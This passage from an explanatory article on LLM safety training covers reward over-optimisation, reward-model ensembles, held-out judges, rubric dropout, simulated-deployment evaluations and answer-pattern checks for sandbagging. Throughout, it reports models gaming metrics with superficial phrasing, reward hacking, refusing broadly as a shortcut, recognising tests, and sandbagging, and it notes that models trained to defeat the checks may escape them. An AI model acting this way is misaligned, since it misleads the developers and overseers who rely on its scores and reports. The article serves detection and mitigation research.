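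Developers of training methods still use this approach. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, trains for one main objective and sets a minimum for each of the others.

In the running example, the developer could train for usefulness and use the five baseline rates as limits. Once harmful compliance is down to 4%, refusing more harmful requests brings no further reward. The model that refuses one prompt in five would far exceed the 8% limit on over-refusal. However, limits don't stop a model from meeting a single metric superficially, for instance by using the candid-sounding phrases. They are also subject to sampling error. A model with a true harmful compliance rate of 5% has about an 18% chance of meeting a 4% limit on 500 prompts.

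### Training on the worst score

A stricter alternative is to reward only the lowest of several scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement between human raters, and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation. Taking the lowest score prevented it, and so did subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the five models from the average. With reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Without an ensemble, preventing over-optimisation required making that penalty 20 times as large,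 which reduced performance.

By contrast, Eisenstein and colleagues, using real human preferences, found that taking the lowest score did worse than the average, the median or an average with a penalty for disagreement. Ensembles helped, particularly when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but they failed wherever all members made the same mistake. For example, summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality. The two studies used different models, data and measures of quality, so it isn't clear why they disagree about the lowest score. Later work has mainly reduced the computing resources ensembles need, for example by letting the members share most of one model, according to *UMM-RM* (2025).

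The lowest score in a reward-model ensemble is a cautious estimate because all the members estimate the same thing, whereas the components of a safety composite measure different things. In the running example, training on the worst failure rate would target only sycophancy until it fell from 23% to 13%, the level of reward hacking, and would not address harmful compliance.

Dividing each rate by its own limit largely fixes this. With the baseline rates as limits, the worst component is harmful compliance, at 1.5 times its limit. If the model then refused one prompt in five, the shortcut that improved the four-metric average, the worst component would be over-refusal, at three times its limit, and the score would get worse.

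### Held-out metrics and changing targets

Held-out metrics can reveal over-optimisation but can't prevent it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical criteria with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't make their scores move in opposite directions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per word, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training step.

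A stronger judge isn't enough if it uses the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model when they graded without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A held-out metric for a safety composite should therefore differ from the components in what it measures as well as in who grades it.

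Real conversations are a promising source of tests. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models took these simulations for tests about as often as they did real production conversations, which was not true of traditional evaluations. The simulations also gave better forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, they were more accurate than the previous model's production rate in 8 of 11 cases. For agents, a second model has to make up the tools' output, and inconsistencies in that output can still reveal that the conversation is a test.

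Even real-world use can stop being a held-out test. OpenAI describes how developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new evaluations, then work to improve the results.

Yang and colleagues also tried changing the target during training by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut would work every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's score over the last 200 steps averaged 57.4% with half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training. Leaving out half the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

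Dropping criteria independently works badly when several measure the same thing. If each of three refusal metrics is dropped with a probability of one half, all three are absent in only one step out of eight. Dropping them as a group with the same probability removes the reward for refusing in half the steps. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

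### Looking for unusual patterns of answers

The item response model from an earlier section can also test whether a model's answers fit together. If a prompt is easy, almost every model passes it, so a model that fails easy prompts and passes hard ones is unusual even if its total is normal. Suppose the formula gives a model a 90% chance of passing one prompt and a 10% chance of passing another. Passing the first and failing the second has a probability of 81%, while the reverse has a probability of 1%. The check adds up the logarithms of these probabilities,

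l = Σ_j [x_j ln P_j + (1 − x_j) ln(1 − P_j)]

where x_j is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It then compares the total with what the formula predicts for a model of that ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on the models described earlier that they had told to be extra cautious, either on every prompt or only on some. They call this extra caution sandbagging, which usually means deliberately doing badly on a test. They set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

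| Instruction applied to | Flagged by answer pattern alone | Flagged when combined with past ability |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompts only | 80–100% | 94–97% |
| Every prompt | 35% | 94–97% |

A model that is extra cautious on every prompt looks much like a strict one, so its pattern of answers is often normal. Comparing its current ability with an earlier measurement reveals the change.

That comparison is less useful during safety training, because the developer wants the model to refuse more harmful requests. A jump in ability could mean that training has worked, that the model now refuses everything, or that it recognises the test. The false alarm rate is also a bigger problem within a run, because neighbouring checkpoints behave in mostly the same way and the check would probably flag an honest but unusual model repeatedly.

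The tests also covered only models that were following an instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test the checks on models trained to defeat them, and they say such models might be harder to detect. Training on a composite could unintentionally have a similar effect if the improvement spreads evenly over easy and hard prompts. A developer could test this by over-training a copy of the model on the composite until a held-out metric gets worse, then seeing whether the checks flag it.
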